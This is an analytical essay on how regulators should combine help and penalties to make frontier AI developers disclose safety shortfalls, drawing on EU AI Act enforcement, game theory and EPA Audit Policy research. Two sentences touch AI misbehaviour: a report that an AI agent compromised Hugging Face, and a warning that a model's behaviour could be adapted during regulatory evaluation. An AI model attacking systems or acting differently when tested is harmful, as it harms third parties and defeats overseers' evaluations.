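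Downs and colleagues show that good compliance with easy treaties is poor evidence that sanctions are unnecessary, but they don't show that sanctions would make states comply with hard ones. Penalties could also encourage the easy commitments that Downs and colleagues criticise, because a developer that faces a fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less next time.

### What outsiders are owed

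Another argument for sanctions, which doesn't depend on how developers respond to them, is fairness to the people a shortfall harms. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts tools and models for AI developers. If a reviewer traced an incident of this kind to a shortfall and responded only with advice, the developer would get better controls at public expense while the outside victim was left with the damage. People harmed in this way did not agree to the review, and they have a fair claim that the company responsible should face some consequence. The epicenter.works open letter to EU leaders, *Keep AI Act National Implementation On Track*, makes a related point about the AI Act as a whole, that AI-related harms cannot be effectively prevented or addressed until EU countries pass the national laws the Act requires.

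This argument supports consequences more clearly than it supports fines. A fine usually goes to the government, so compensating the victim would require a liability claim or an order to repair the damage. It is also hard to reconcile with leniency. A 90% discount may be justified in exchange for a confession, but someone harmed by the shortfall could reasonably object that the regulator has given up most of the penalty.

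Campaigners pressed for early penalties just before the Commission's fining powers began in August 2026. SaferAI, other organisations and individual researchers wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the rules would be credible only if the Commission imposed penalties where warranted, according to Tech Policy Press. The director of CERNAI, a research centre, signed what appears to be the same letter. CERNAI lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament among the other signatories.

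Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Commission to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, and not to wait for a major incident. By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that the Commission's requests did not in themselves establish any breach. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reports that the Commission was also facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

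Economic theory gives some support to Touzet's point about timing. Developers have to guess *p* and *F*, and the first few cases will be their best evidence, so it matters a lot which case comes first. An early fine for a developer that hid a shortfall would make concealment look riskier, but if the developer had come forward, the fine would make reporting look riskier and other companies might well learn to keep quiet.

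### Where the arithmetic is weak

Nobody knows *p*, the chance of discovery, for AI developers, and the answers in the invented example depend on it. If *p* were 4% instead of 10%, concealment would cost only $2 million on average, and help worth $4 million would no longer be enough to make the developer report. At 20%, concealment would cost $10 million on average, and the developer would report without any help.

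The chance may be low, partly because a skipped internal test may leave no trace outside the company. Touzet estimated that only about 35 people at the AI Office work on enforcement. A Commission official counted 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team, and the Commission has proposed adding 38 posts to the Office. Even a direct test can mislead if the developer knows that it is happening. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, warned that a developer could adapt its model's behaviour during the test. It therefore welcomed a proposal to let the Commission make developers switch off logging that could track the Commission's evaluations.

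In theory, bigger fines can make up for a low chance of discovery, but the law caps them. A 10% chance of California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation amounts to an expected fine of $100,000, which is unlikely to change a decision about a major release. The EU's cap of 3% of worldwide turnover allows much larger fines. A company with a turnover of about $2.7 billion could face the $80 million penalty in the example.

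Publicity could matter more than a fine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that admitting a shortfall in public would cost a developer $100 million in lost customers, and that being exposed later would cost it $150 million. With a 10% chance of exposure, silence costs $15 million on average. A $50 million fine raises that to $20 million, still far below the $100 million cost of admitting the shortfall. A confidential report would remove most of that $100 million cost, so in this case confidentiality would encourage reporting more than the fine would, though it would also leave the public uninformed.

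Many people shape a company's decisions, but Becker's theory requires only that higher expected penalties push behaviour in the right direction. He explicitly rejected the idea that it assumes perfect knowledge or instant calculation. There is some evidence that penalties have this effect. Rechtschaffen (2000), reviewing environmental enforcement in the United States, concluded that deterrence works and that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions, although he also wanted regulators to give companies more help. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that US facilities were more likely to disclose environmental violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them.

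It is less clear whether a penalty on a company affects the person who decides what to report. Pfaff and Sanchirico treat the company as a unit. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, separate sanctions on a company from those on its employees. They note that schemes for corporate self-reports often shield the employees involved as well, while schemes for employees who report on their own are rare. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date may prefer to bury a failed test even when the company would be better off reporting it, particularly if the manager expects to leave before anyone finds out. But a company that hides a failed test needs many people to keep quiet, and a single engineer who contacts the AI Office's anonymous inbox can make an unlikely discovery certain.

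## The case for combining help and penalties, or separating them

A developer with something to admit may have less to lose by staying silent, both when its reviewer can only help and when its reviewer mainly punishes. Two designs are meant to avoid this. One gives both jobs to a single body, which starts with help and moves up to penalties if the developer doesn't respond. The other gives the jobs to separate bodies and bars the one that punishes from seeing what the developer told the one that helps.

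Both designs back help with the threat of penalties. A body that does both jobs can later use an admission against a developer that fails to fix the problem, but a firewall between the two jobs prevents this.

### Scholz's game

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, asked when a regulator and a firm would cooperate if each cared only about its own results. He started from two California pollution cases. In one, the regulator let a firm change its production process instead of installing the equipment the rules required. The change reduced emissions by about 100 tons a year and cost the firm perhaps $2 million a year. In another district, a firm fought a similar rule for years and then installed the smallest legal device, which reduced emissions by at most 75 tons and probably cost more than $3 million a year. Scholz made up the other two outcomes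 in the table.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm pays $2m; emissions fall 100 tons | Firm pays $4m; emissions fall 125 tons |
| **Firm evades** | Firm pays $1m; emissions fall 50 tons | Firm pays $3m; emissions fall 75 tons |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the regulator does. The regulator gains 25 tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because they end up with evasion and strict enforcement although both would prefer compliance and flexibility.

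Repeated meetings can change the result if the regulator plays "tit for tat", being flexible with firms that complied last time and strict with firms that evaded. A firm that evades still saves $1 million this year. After that it can keep evading, at $3 million a year instead of $2 million, or comply again and pay $4 million for one year to win back flexible treatment. Either way, evading isn't worthwhile if the firm values a dollar next year at more than 50 cents today. Scholz put the figure for an average industrial corporation at about 80 cents.

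That figure must also be reduced for the chance that there is no next round. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that legislators will scrap the rules before its next review, its 80 cents falls to 40 and evasion becomes the better choice. Slow detection has a similar effect. If the regulator needs two years to find out what the developer did, the 80 cents falls to 64. If it needs four, the figure is about 41, which is too little to sustain cooperation.

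In Scholz's model, the overall level of penalties matters less than the difference between what cooperative and evasive firms pay. In another of his examples, cooperation requires a firm to value next year's dollar at 67 cents or more. Lighter penalties for compliant firms and for firms under flexible enforcement lower this to 24 cents. Letting firms under flexible enforcement meet the same goals for 10% less money instead lowers it to 23 cents. For an AI developer, this might mean being allowed to replace a required safety test with a cheaper one that works equally well.

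In *The Regulation Dilemma*, Potoski and Prakash (2004) apply similar reasoning to companies that police themselves and report their own violations in return for lighter treatment. Cooperation is best for both sides only if both cooperate. A government that expects evasion does better with deterrence, and a company that expects rigid enforcement has a strong incentive to evade. Coors disclosed its ethanol emissions and then faced a demand for more than $1 million. This put it in the worst position in Scholz's table, where the firm cooperates and the regulator is strict.

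### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *The Benign Big Gun*, also recommend tit for tat, but they don't assume that firms care only about money. Braithwaite had interviewed and observed managers in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. Many cared about profit and also about obeying the law and doing their work well, and a manager's priorities could change from day to day. Managers who are thinking about money will exploit a regulator that only persuades, while starting with punishment insults conscientious managers, who may then stop policing themselves.

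Their answer is an enforcement pyramid, in which the regulator starts with persuasion and imposes steadily heavier penalties on a company that keeps refusing to comply. Persuasion should settle most cases, because companies know that penalties will follow if they refuse.

Suppose a developer tells the EU AI Office about a serious incident three weeks after the deadline. The example pyramid in the book has six levels, which the case might climb as follows:

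1. **Persuasion.** An official asks what went wrong and learns that nobody at the company had authority to decide what counted as an incident. The Office helps the company write a procedure.
2. **Warning letter.** The company doesn't adopt the procedure, and its next report is late too. The Office warns it in writing that it will face a fine if this continues.
3. **Civil fine.** A third report is late. The Commission fines the company, though far less than the maximum.
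4. **Criminal prosecution.** The Commission can't prosecute, so this level is missing. A much larger fine would have to take its place.
5. **Suspension.** The Commission restricts the model in the EU until the company shows that it can report on time.
6. **Loss of licence.** Developers don't need a licence to offer a model in the EU, but the Commission can order them to withdraw or recall it.

If the company fixes its procedure at any point, the Office should return to persuasion. Forgiveness gives the company a reason to reform.

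If the Office in this example escalated because of lateness alone, the next developer to miss a deadline might decide not to report. It would be safer to escalate when a company refuses to fix a problem, and to start several levels higher when a company has hidden one. Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to get tough with companies that exploit a cooperative approach, and hiding a problem does exploit it.

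They also write that inspectors who arrive as tough enforcers learn little, while friendly ones learn enough to be tough later. Braithwaite often saw a mine's safety director or a nursing home's director of nursing take the inspector aside, explain that head office would not pay for a repair, and point to the files that proved it. Such people talk partly because they think it is right and partly because they expect cooperation to protect them from punishment, so a regulator that never punished would hear less. A safety researcher at an AI company who wants a test done, but whose managers want to launch, could use an inspector in the same way.

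However, this means a visit meant to help a company can produce the evidence for fining it. Once companies realise that, they may well send a lawyer to every meeting.

### Do regulators escalate in practice?

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, note that researchers had rarely tested responsive regulation theory as a whole. They measured how firms perceived a regulator to react, and to respond to the firms' own reactions, from investigation to enforcement. The wider project studied the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), according to Melbourne Law School's *Related Projects*.

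Nielsen and Parker tested two versions of the theory, one based on tit for tat and the other on restorative justice, which tries to repair harm and relationships through dialogue. They found little evidence that tit for tat was happening at all. Where it did happen, limited evidence suggested that it improved firms' behaviour but not their attitudes. They found clearer evidence for the restorative version, which improved attitudes but not behaviour.

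The study found too little tit for tat to provide much evidence of how well it works. It is better evidence that regulators find tit for tat hard to do, or at least hard to do in a way that firms notice. In a related article, *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen found that firms that saw the ACCC as both strong and fair had better attitudes to compliance and managed it better. Only a minority of firms saw the ACCC as responsive.

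*Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and Van Wijk, 2009) found that inspectors used different styles in comparable cases, and that businesses tended to see them as more coercive than they meant to be. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake about an office that has only recently gained the power to fine it, for example by taking a polite question about a late report as the first step towards a penalty.

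A regulator can also get stuck at the bottom of the pyramid. In Scholz's table, being strict always gains the regulator 25 tons. If it values the political support it earns by being flexible more than those 25 tons, it will be flexible with everyone, and firms will evade. Rechtschaffen (1998), in *Deterrence vs. Cooperation and the Evolving Theory of Environmental Enforcement*, describes a 1996 audit in Virginia that found the state had not taken meaningful action against persistent and serious polluters.

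Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a regulator that rarely uses its powers is succeeding. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a group of Australian agencies that hardly ever used their enormous powers, such as closing a business or keeping an expensive new drug off the market. Companies may have complied because they feared those powers, or the agencies may have been unwilling to use them.

### What a firewall has to block

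A firewall is meant to let a company talk to the body that helps it without giving evidence to the body that can fine it. NASA's handling of pilots' reports for the FAA is the standard example. Information can pass between the two bodies in several ways, and a firewall that fails to block even one may not reassure anybody.

Documents are the most obvious way for information to pass from the helper to the enforcement body, so the rule has to cover the developer's report, the helper's notes and any test results the helper produces. It should not cover the developer's own logs and emails, or a company could shield evidence from enforcement by giving the helper a copy. The designers also have to decide whether the enforcement body can use a report to decide where to look, even if it can't quote it. If it can, the report may still start an investigation that ends in a fine. Banning this use gives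 more protection, but then the enforcement body may have to prove that it found each case independently.

Staff can pass on what they remember, so a firewall needs separate managers, a rule against the helper's staff testifying, and a waiting period before those staff can take enforcement jobs. Two teams under one director would struggle to convince a developer that they never share information.

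Subpoenas are the hardest route to block. An agreement between two agencies doesn't bind courts, legislators or other agencies, so real protection usually requires a statute. Rechtschaffen reports that between 1993 and 1998, 23 US states passed laws for businesses that found environmental violations through internal audits and corrected them. The laws gave them either immunity or a privilege that keeps audit documents out of legal proceedings. Even a statute may not bind courts in another country. A nonprofit evaluator can promise confidentiality in a contract, but it can't promise to defy a court order. The FTC has already taken an interest in METR.

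Even a perfect firewall may not give a developer enough reason to tell a helper about a shortfall. In the earlier invented example, reporting cost the developer $6 million apart from any penalty, the help was worth $4 million, and concealment carried a 10% chance of a $50 million penalty. Telling a helper behind a firewall has a net cost of $2 million, but the enforcement body might still discover the shortfall by itself, which adds an expected $5 million. The total is $7 million, compared with $5 million for staying silent. The expected penalty is the same either way, so it gives the developer no reason to tell the helper. If the enforcement body waives the penalty for developers that went to the helper first, telling the helper costs only $2 million, and the developer does so. Help that fixes the shortfall before anyone else finds it has some of the same effect.

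### Serious shortfalls and the usual exceptions

The main drawback of a firewall is that the body with the power to punish may never learn of serious shortfalls. For example, a helper might discover that a developer has released a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The helper might then spend months persuading the company to run the test while legally barred from telling the people who could restrict the model.

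Designers usually respond with exceptions for deliberate, criminal or repeated conduct:

- A company that broke a rule on purpose did not lack knowledge or skill, so advice is unlikely to cure the problem. Without this exception, it could plan a violation and file a report as insurance.
- A crime may have victims, and a safety agency has no business bargaining away their case.
- If a company repeats a shortfall after receiving help, the help has probably failed.

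Each exception makes reporting riskier, and the one for deliberate conduct can also make reports less accurate. A developer that skipped a test to save time has a reason to blame a software fault. The helper would then have to investigate the company's motives, which is a prosecutor's job. The aviation system avoids some of this because the FAA, not NASA, decides whether a violation was inadvertent. An exception for repeated conduct is also hard to apply, because a helper that deletes names can't count how often a company has reported the same thing.

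Rechtschaffen objects more broadly to policies that automatically rule out sanctions, because they remove the regulator's discretion. But that discretion worries a company deciding whether to report. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, add that interest groups can put more pressure on regulators who have discretion over which firms to target.

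### How the two designs fit AI developers

There are few frontier developers, so the AI Office can deal with each major one often enough to remember how it behaved, which helps a regulator that plays tit for tat. Scholz cites figures showing that the US workplace safety agency had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while a food inspectorate with a more cooperative reputation had one for every 77. But a small industry can also organise, and Scholz warns that firms acting together could offer to comply with a weaker standard, which a regulator might accept if its only alternative is strict enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is a second pyramid for the whole industry, which starts with self-regulation and ends with detailed rules and automatic penalties. One company's misconduct could then bring tighter rules for all of them, so its rivals would have a reason to restrain it.

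With so few developers, it is also hard to hide who filed a report. Defenders of firewalls can reply that even if the enforcement body guesses the developer's name, it still can't use the report. That protects the developer from a fine, but not from how its customers or the press might react.

The top penalty may be too drastic to use. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. Everyone knows it will almost never do so, so few take its threats seriously. Withdrawing an AI model that thousands of businesses rely on would be at least as hard. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend adding penalties in between, which for AI might include more frequent inspections or a delay to the developer's next release. California's law has a different problem, which is that it offers little help and its heaviest penalties are only modest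 fines.

More levels won't help a regulator that lacks political support. Parker (2006), in *The “Compliance” Trap*, illustrates this with Australian cartel enforcement. Where politicians don't treat an offence as morally serious, businesses are likely to see the regulator's moral criticism as unfair, and large ones may lobby to weaken the regulator. Most regulators would then probably enforce the law softly to avoid conflict. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) likewise hypothesises that tit for tat works only as well as the regulator can align the law and people's moral views. Moving penalties to a separate body would not remove this pressure, but the body offering help could keep working.

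The rules for AI are also taking shape. Ayres and Braithwaite think regulators should rely more on persuasion in industries that change too fast for detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues recommend a compatible approach for frontier AI, starting with broad principles and close oversight and adding more specific rules later. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. But a regulator must be able to show a breach before it can escalate, which is easy with a missed reporting deadline and much harder with a principle such as "AI systems should be safe". Under a firewall, the people writing the rules would still need to know what the helper was learning, so the helper would have to pass on general lessons without names.

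Escalation can also end the access that help depends on. A developer that admits an evaluator voluntarily may shut it out after one harsh criticism. The AI Office can demand documents by law, so it would lose goodwill but not its right to see them. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that a regulator can confront a company's managers while staying on good terms with its safety staff, and that quick forgiveness repairs much of the damage. Supporters of separation reply that the helper never has to threaten anyone. But the enforcement body then has to find shortfalls without the helper's reports. If it can't, the arrangement works much like supportive review without penalties.

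## Does the threat of penalties bring disclosure or suppress it?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspects and fines polluters, but since 1995 its Audit Policy has reduced the fine for companies that report their own violations. This is much like the arrangement Kaplow and Shavell described in theory. Researchers have used the EPA's records to study which companies came forward, what they admitted and what they did next. AI regulation is too new to have a comparable record.

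### What the Audit Policy offers

A federal environmental fine generally has two parts. The "gravity" part reflects how serious the violation was, and the other part recovers what the company gained by breaking the rule. According to the EPA, a company escapes the whole gravity part if it meets nine conditions:

1. It found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system.
2. It found the violation voluntarily, rather than through monitoring that the law already required.
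3. It told the agency in writing within 21 days.
4. It did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway.
5. It corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days of finding it.
6. It took steps to stop the violation from happening again.
7. The facility had no closely related violation in the past three years, and the company had no pattern of them across its facilities in the past five.
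8. The violation caused no serious harm, created no imminent danger and broke no existing order or settlement.
9. It cooperated with the agency.

A company that misses only the first condition gets 75% off. Either way, the EPA can still make it pay back what it gained.

A company has 21 days to disclose (10 until 2000), starting when any employee has reasonable grounds to think there may be a violation. It also can't qualify if it waits until the EPA has announced an inspection or investigation, or until someone has given notice of a lawsuit (Stafford 2007, *Should You Turn Yourself In?*).

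The policy guides EPA staff but gives companies no enforceable right to a penalty reduction, though they usually got one. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) uses EPA records from 2001 to 2005, which include the penalty reduction for 70% of disclosures. Of those disclosures, 97% received a complete waiver. Few facilities used the policy, however. In 2005, about 1,500 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities the EPA regulated disclosed a violation. The agency inspected or evaluated 21,000 facilities that year.

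### Who comes forward

In *Turning Themselves In*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used a comprehensive dataset on the Audit Policy to test what made facilities more likely to disclose violations. Recent inspections and enforcement actions increased disclosure, as did an EPA initiative that narrowly targeted a facility for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more. There was some evidence that state immunity laws increased disclosure, but none that audit privilege did. This makes sense because privilege only keeps audit documents out of legal proceedings, and a company that reports a violation has already revealed the most damaging fact in its audit.

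These results suggest that fear of getting caught brings companies forward, but companies may also come forward because of what they learn from letters and inspections. When the EPA wrote to small steel mills about the policy, it invited them to report violations "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections" (Toffel and Short, 2007, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*). A letter like that contains a threat, but it also reminds managers that leniency exists and may tell them which violations to look for. Similarly, a plant's staff can learn from an inspection about a rule they had overlooked.

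In Stafford's study of hazardous-waste facilities, those that were inspected often were more likely to disclose, and those that disclosed could expect fewer inspections afterwards. Some may have disclosed to reduce inspections rather than because they feared what inspectors would find.

A 2006 study in *Criminology*, however, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions made companies more likely to use the policy. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy in fiscal years 1999 and 2000 with 551 chosen at random from the thousands that the EPA caught violating environmental law in the same period. The study concluded that regulators can do little to increase self-policing.

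The choice of comparison group could explain much of the disagreement. Regulators catch many violators by inspecting them, so facilities that were caught have probably had more inspections than most. Suppose inspectors had recently visited 20% of all facilities, but 40% of both those that disclosed and those the EPA caught. Disclosers would have been inspected at twice the rate of facilities overall, but inspections would seem to have no effect if the study compared disclosers only with facilities that were caught.

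However, caught companies have one advantage as a comparison group, because all of them had something to disclose. A facility that never reports a violation may not have one. Inspectors also tend to visit facilities where they expect trouble, and those probably have more to report. Short and Toffel's result may therefore overstate the effect of inspections if the available data don't fully capture how many violations each facility has. The *Criminology* study probably understates it. That study also looked at whole companies, and an inspection that alarms the managers of one plant may have little effect on a large company's overall behaviour.

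An earlier study by Stretesky and Gabriel, which Toffel and Short summarise, also compared disclosers with companies that regulators had caught, in this case for violating the Clean Air Act. Companies in heavily inspected industries and regions were more likely to disclose. It is harder to attribute this pattern to a company's own bad record, because a company doesn't choose how often inspectors visit its competitors. The finding suggests that companies respond to how common inspections are around them, even if inspections of their own premises make little difference.

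The evidence modestly favours the view that inspections bring disclosures. These studies provide much less evidence about the effect of penalties for shortfalls that companies admit to, because the EPA waived nearly all of those penalties. The threat therefore fell mainly on companies that kept quiet, which fits the rule that a company reports when it expects to lose less by reporting than by concealing. A regulator that inspected as often but fined every company that confessed might get very different results. None of these studies compares the Audit Policy with that approach or with a regime that never fines anybody.

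### Mostly small violations

Less encouragingly, companies almost never volunteered that they had released pollution illegally. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared self-reported violations in the EPA's files from 1994 to 1999 with violations in the agency's ordinary cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations, but only 17.0% of those in ordinary cases.

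A paperwork failure can be serious, for example if firefighters don't know that a building contains acid, so the researchers also compared the fines the EPA proposed before any discount. The average was $5,674 for a self-reported violation, $17,800 in cases the EPA handled itself and $527,236 in cases it took to court. Self-reported violations also drew lower fines than the EPA's own cases under the same law, except under the Clean Air Act, which had only four self-reported violations.

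Part of this pattern comes from the policy's conditions. It excludes violations that caused serious harm and those found through legally required monitoring, which is how many companies would discover illegal emissions. Pfaff and colleagues doubted that required monitoring explained the pattern, because EPA inspectors kept finding emissions violations that the monitoring should have caught.

The way the discount works may matter more. Let *F* be the whole fine, *x* the share of it that reflects gravity, and *p* the chance that the EPA would find the violation by itself. A company that reports pays only the other part, *F*(1 − *x*), while one that keeps quiet expects to pay *pF*. Reporting is cheaper when

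*x* > 1 − *p*

Willingness to report depends on the share of the fine that the EPA is prepared to waive, so doubling both parts of the fine would not make anyone more willing to report. If the EPA has a 10% chance of finding the violation, the gravity part, which it would waive, must make up more than 90% of the fine for reporting to lower the expected fine.

Paperwork violations often pass this test, because a company saves little by not filling in a form. The telephone company GTE reported about 600 violations, most of them failures to tell state agencies and fire departments about batteries filled with sulphuric acid. The EPA waived a gravity penalty of $2.38 million, or 98% of the total, and GTE paid $52,264. Pfaff and colleagues found similarly low savings in five of seven other cases with the necessary figures. They couldn't test the explanation across the whole set because the EPA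 didn't publish the two parts of each fine.

Unlike GTE, an AI developer that skips a safety test to release a model a month early gains mainly a month of sales. If that gain made up 60% of the fine, a developer that reported itself under a discount like the EPA's would still pay that 60%. Reporting would therefore be worthwhile only if the regulator had more than a 60% chance of finding out on its own. Developers would report late forms and missing signatures but not skipped tests.

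If regulators also let firms that confess keep what they gained from the violation, firms could profit by breaking the rules and reporting themselves before an inspection. Pfaff and colleagues imagine a factory that expects an inspection every December. It switches off its pollution filter in January, claims to discover the fault in November, reports it and keeps the savings. An AI regulator that let developers keep the profits from an early release would encourage the same behavior.

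Some companies may also have disclosed small violations to distract the EPA from large ones, the risk that Pfaff and Sanchirico had raised in theory. Pfaff and colleagues have no direct evidence of this, but if it happened, the policy diverted EPA staff from more important work.

More recent figures suggest that most self-reported violations still involve paperwork. In the 1990s data, 72% were violations of the law that requires companies to tell local authorities about hazardous chemicals. Between 2016 and 2020, that law accounted for 55.3% of the violations submitted through the EPA's online system, according to the EPA (2021).

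### What disclosers did next

Even a trivial report might be useful as a sign that the company is getting serious about compliance. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) tested this with facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Almost any company can adopt a code of conduct, so a regulator learns little from one. Admitting to a violation is riskier, and companies that don't intend to improve may be less willing to do it.

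On average, facilities that committed to policing themselves later had fewer abnormal events that caused toxic pollution. Regulators also inspected them less often, which the paper calls an "inspection holiday". Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but Toffel and Short found no evidence of either among those with poor records.

A confession therefore seems to have predicted improvement only when it came from a facility that the regulator already had reason to trust. Toffel and Short found no sign that it predicted improvement at facilities with a history of violations, and regulators seem to have judged this correctly.

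*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) reports that facilities that disclosed violations improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. The environmental result is more persuasive, because a 2007 draft of the paper raised the possibility that inspectors go easier on a facility that has earned their goodwill, so its compliance record might improve even if its behaviour didn't. Companies also chose whether to disclose, so some may have been planning to clean up anyway.

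Stafford found a different pattern in hazardous waste, where facilities with poor records got the larger reduction in inspections. The two results concern different laws, and a facility with a good record may already have had few inspections to cut. But if regulators reward confessions from poor compliers, companies can exploit that.

Stafford's 2008 paper models how that might happen. The regulator keeps one list of facilities to inspect often and another to inspect rarely. Facilities can break rules on purpose, for example by dumping hazardous waste in an ordinary landfill, or by accident, as when a tank leaks. They can disclose only accidents. If disclosing helps a facility move to the rarely inspected list, more facilities will look for leaks, repair them and report them. But a facility on that list also runs less risk when it dumps waste on purpose. Depending on the costs, disclosing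 accidents can either encourage deliberate compliance or replace it.

In an earlier study, Stafford compared compliance with hazardous-waste rules before and after the Audit Policy began. She found no significant evidence that the policy changed compliance overall, although some state self-policing laws and policies may have reduced violations.

### Cooperative inspectors and self-audits

Companies can only report what they have found, and most of these studies look only at what happens after that. *Coercive vs. Cooperative Enforcement* (Earnhart and Glicksman, 2015) looks at how often companies check for problems in the first place. It surveyed US chemical plants about how often they had audited their own compliance with wastewater limits between 1999 and 2001. A substantial share had not done an audit in that time, while several had done one at least monthly.

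The survey also included seven measures of how cooperative each plant's relationship with its regulator was. Plants reported whether they found the relationship cooperative in general, whether the regulator always treated them fairly, and whether they usually dealt with the same official. They also reported whether they had ever taken a dispute to that official's supervisor, and whether they had ever taken one to an elected politician. The other two measures were whether the regulator was a state agency or a regional EPA office, and whether the plant would let in inspectors who arrived unannounced.

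Plants with more cooperative relationships audited themselves more often. Earnhart and Glicksman conclude that cooperation leads to better environmental management, but the survey can't show which came first. A plant that audits itself every month probably has fewer violations, so its regulator has less reason to be harsh, and it can allow surprise visits without worrying. The answers also reflect how plant staff saw the relationship, and people who resent regulation may both rate inspectors as unfair and do fewer audits.

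The finding is compatible with the evidence on inspections. All these plants had legal limits on what they could discharge, and regulators could inspect and fine them. A plant can be on good terms with an inspector and still expect visits. The survey therefore provides evidence about how regulators enforce the rules, but little evidence about what plants would do without enforcement. It also measured how often plants looked for violations, but not whether they reported what they found.

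### What a count of reports can show

In fiscal 2025 the EPA received and processed 538 voluntary disclosures or audit agreements with new facility owners, covering violations at 957 facilities. From 2016 to 2020, companies made between 499 and 622 submissions a year through its online system. The 2025 total falls within that range, but it includes agreements with new owners, who get more generous terms, and the earlier figures may not count the same things.

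Even if the counting were identical, the meaning of the count would be unclear, as it was in Edmondson's hospitals. The count could stay steady while violations rose if companies admitted to a smaller share of them. The state of enforcement in 2025 is also in dispute. Bogardus (2026), in *Trump EPA touts enforcement. Ex-staffers credit Biden*, describes the EPA celebrating record results soon after environmental groups had reported a historic downturn.

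Disclosures over the next few years may be more revealing. In December 2025, after the fiscal year had ended, the EPA told its staff to prioritize getting companies back into compliance, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*. As companies become less afraid of penalties, disclosures should rise if fear was suppressing them and fall if fear was prompting them. But the count will again be hard to interpret if staff also inspect less or companies commit more violations.

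Counts also depend on what the agency treats as one violation. GTE alone accounted for 600 violations, and Pfaff and colleagues suspect that the EPA counted each unreported battery separately. An agreement with ten other telecommunications companies then covered another 1,300 violations. A high count doesn't show that anyone has examined the reports, either. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2022) warned that, without better internal controls, the EPA could not be sure of spotting disclosures that involved criminal conduct or imminent hazards.

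An experiment could separate the possible explanations. A regulator would randomly choose half of a large group of companies and warn only that half that inspections were about to increase. Later, independent auditors would examine a random sample from each half, including companies that had reported nothing, and search each company's files and premises. The numbers below are invented.

| | Warned | Not warned |
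|---|---|---|
| Violations that existed | 300 | 300 |
| Violations the companies had found | 180 | 120 |
| Violations they reported | 90 | 60 |

The warned group filed 50% more reports, but both groups reported half of what they had found. The warning made companies look harder without making them more willing to disclose. A regulator that saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that the warning had made companies more candid. The auditors would also have to grade each violation by severity, or a rise in trivial reports could hide a fall in important ones. And some companies might keep their findings out of the files.

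There are too few frontier developers to divide into two groups like this, but each has many commitments to check. A reviewer could randomly choose some of the tests in a developer's safety framework, announce that it will inspect the records for those, and later check a random sample of the others. If the developer reported a larger share of its shortfalls on the announced tests than on the others, the prospect of inspection would be the likely reason. This would work best for tests the developer had already run or skipped, because otherwise it might take more care over the announced ones.

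### Looking harder and admitting more

Companies may need one kind of pressure to look for shortfalls and another to admit them. The best evidence on disclosure comes from a regime that combined inspections with an almost automatic waiver of penalties, but companies there mainly admitted shortfalls that had gained them little. A developer with a profitable shortfall would need either a larger reduction in penalties or a much higher chance of detection before reporting was in its interest.

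There is less evidence on what makes companies look for their own violations, and it favours a gentler approach that still includes enforcement. In a 2010 study, Short and Toffel found that facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Companies that make such promises under threat may do only enough to remove the threat.

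A regulator could act on both findings by inspecting every developer regularly and reserving explicit threats for those that hide a problem or refuse to fix it. Developers would then expect inspectors to find their shortfalls, but they wouldn't feel singled out. The Audit Policy research gives little reason to expect that a developer with a long record of shortfalls would change because it had disclosed one, so inspections would have to continue after the disclosure.

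## Do penalties improve performance, or only the reported figures?

An organisation that faces a penalty for poor results can improve the results or falsify the record of them, and falsifying is often easier. A regulator that sees only the organisation's own figures cannot tell which happened. In a few settings, including workplace injuries, ambulances, hospital waiting lists, school tests and factory pollution, researchers have been able to compare reported figures with measurements made by others.

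### Safety inspectors and safety consultants

Inspectors from Washington State's workplace safety agency can issue citations for violations. An employer can also ask the agency for a consultation, in which a visitor looks for hazards and issues no citations, although the employer must correct any violations found (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, 2018). The difference between these visits is close to the difference between sanctioning and supportive review.

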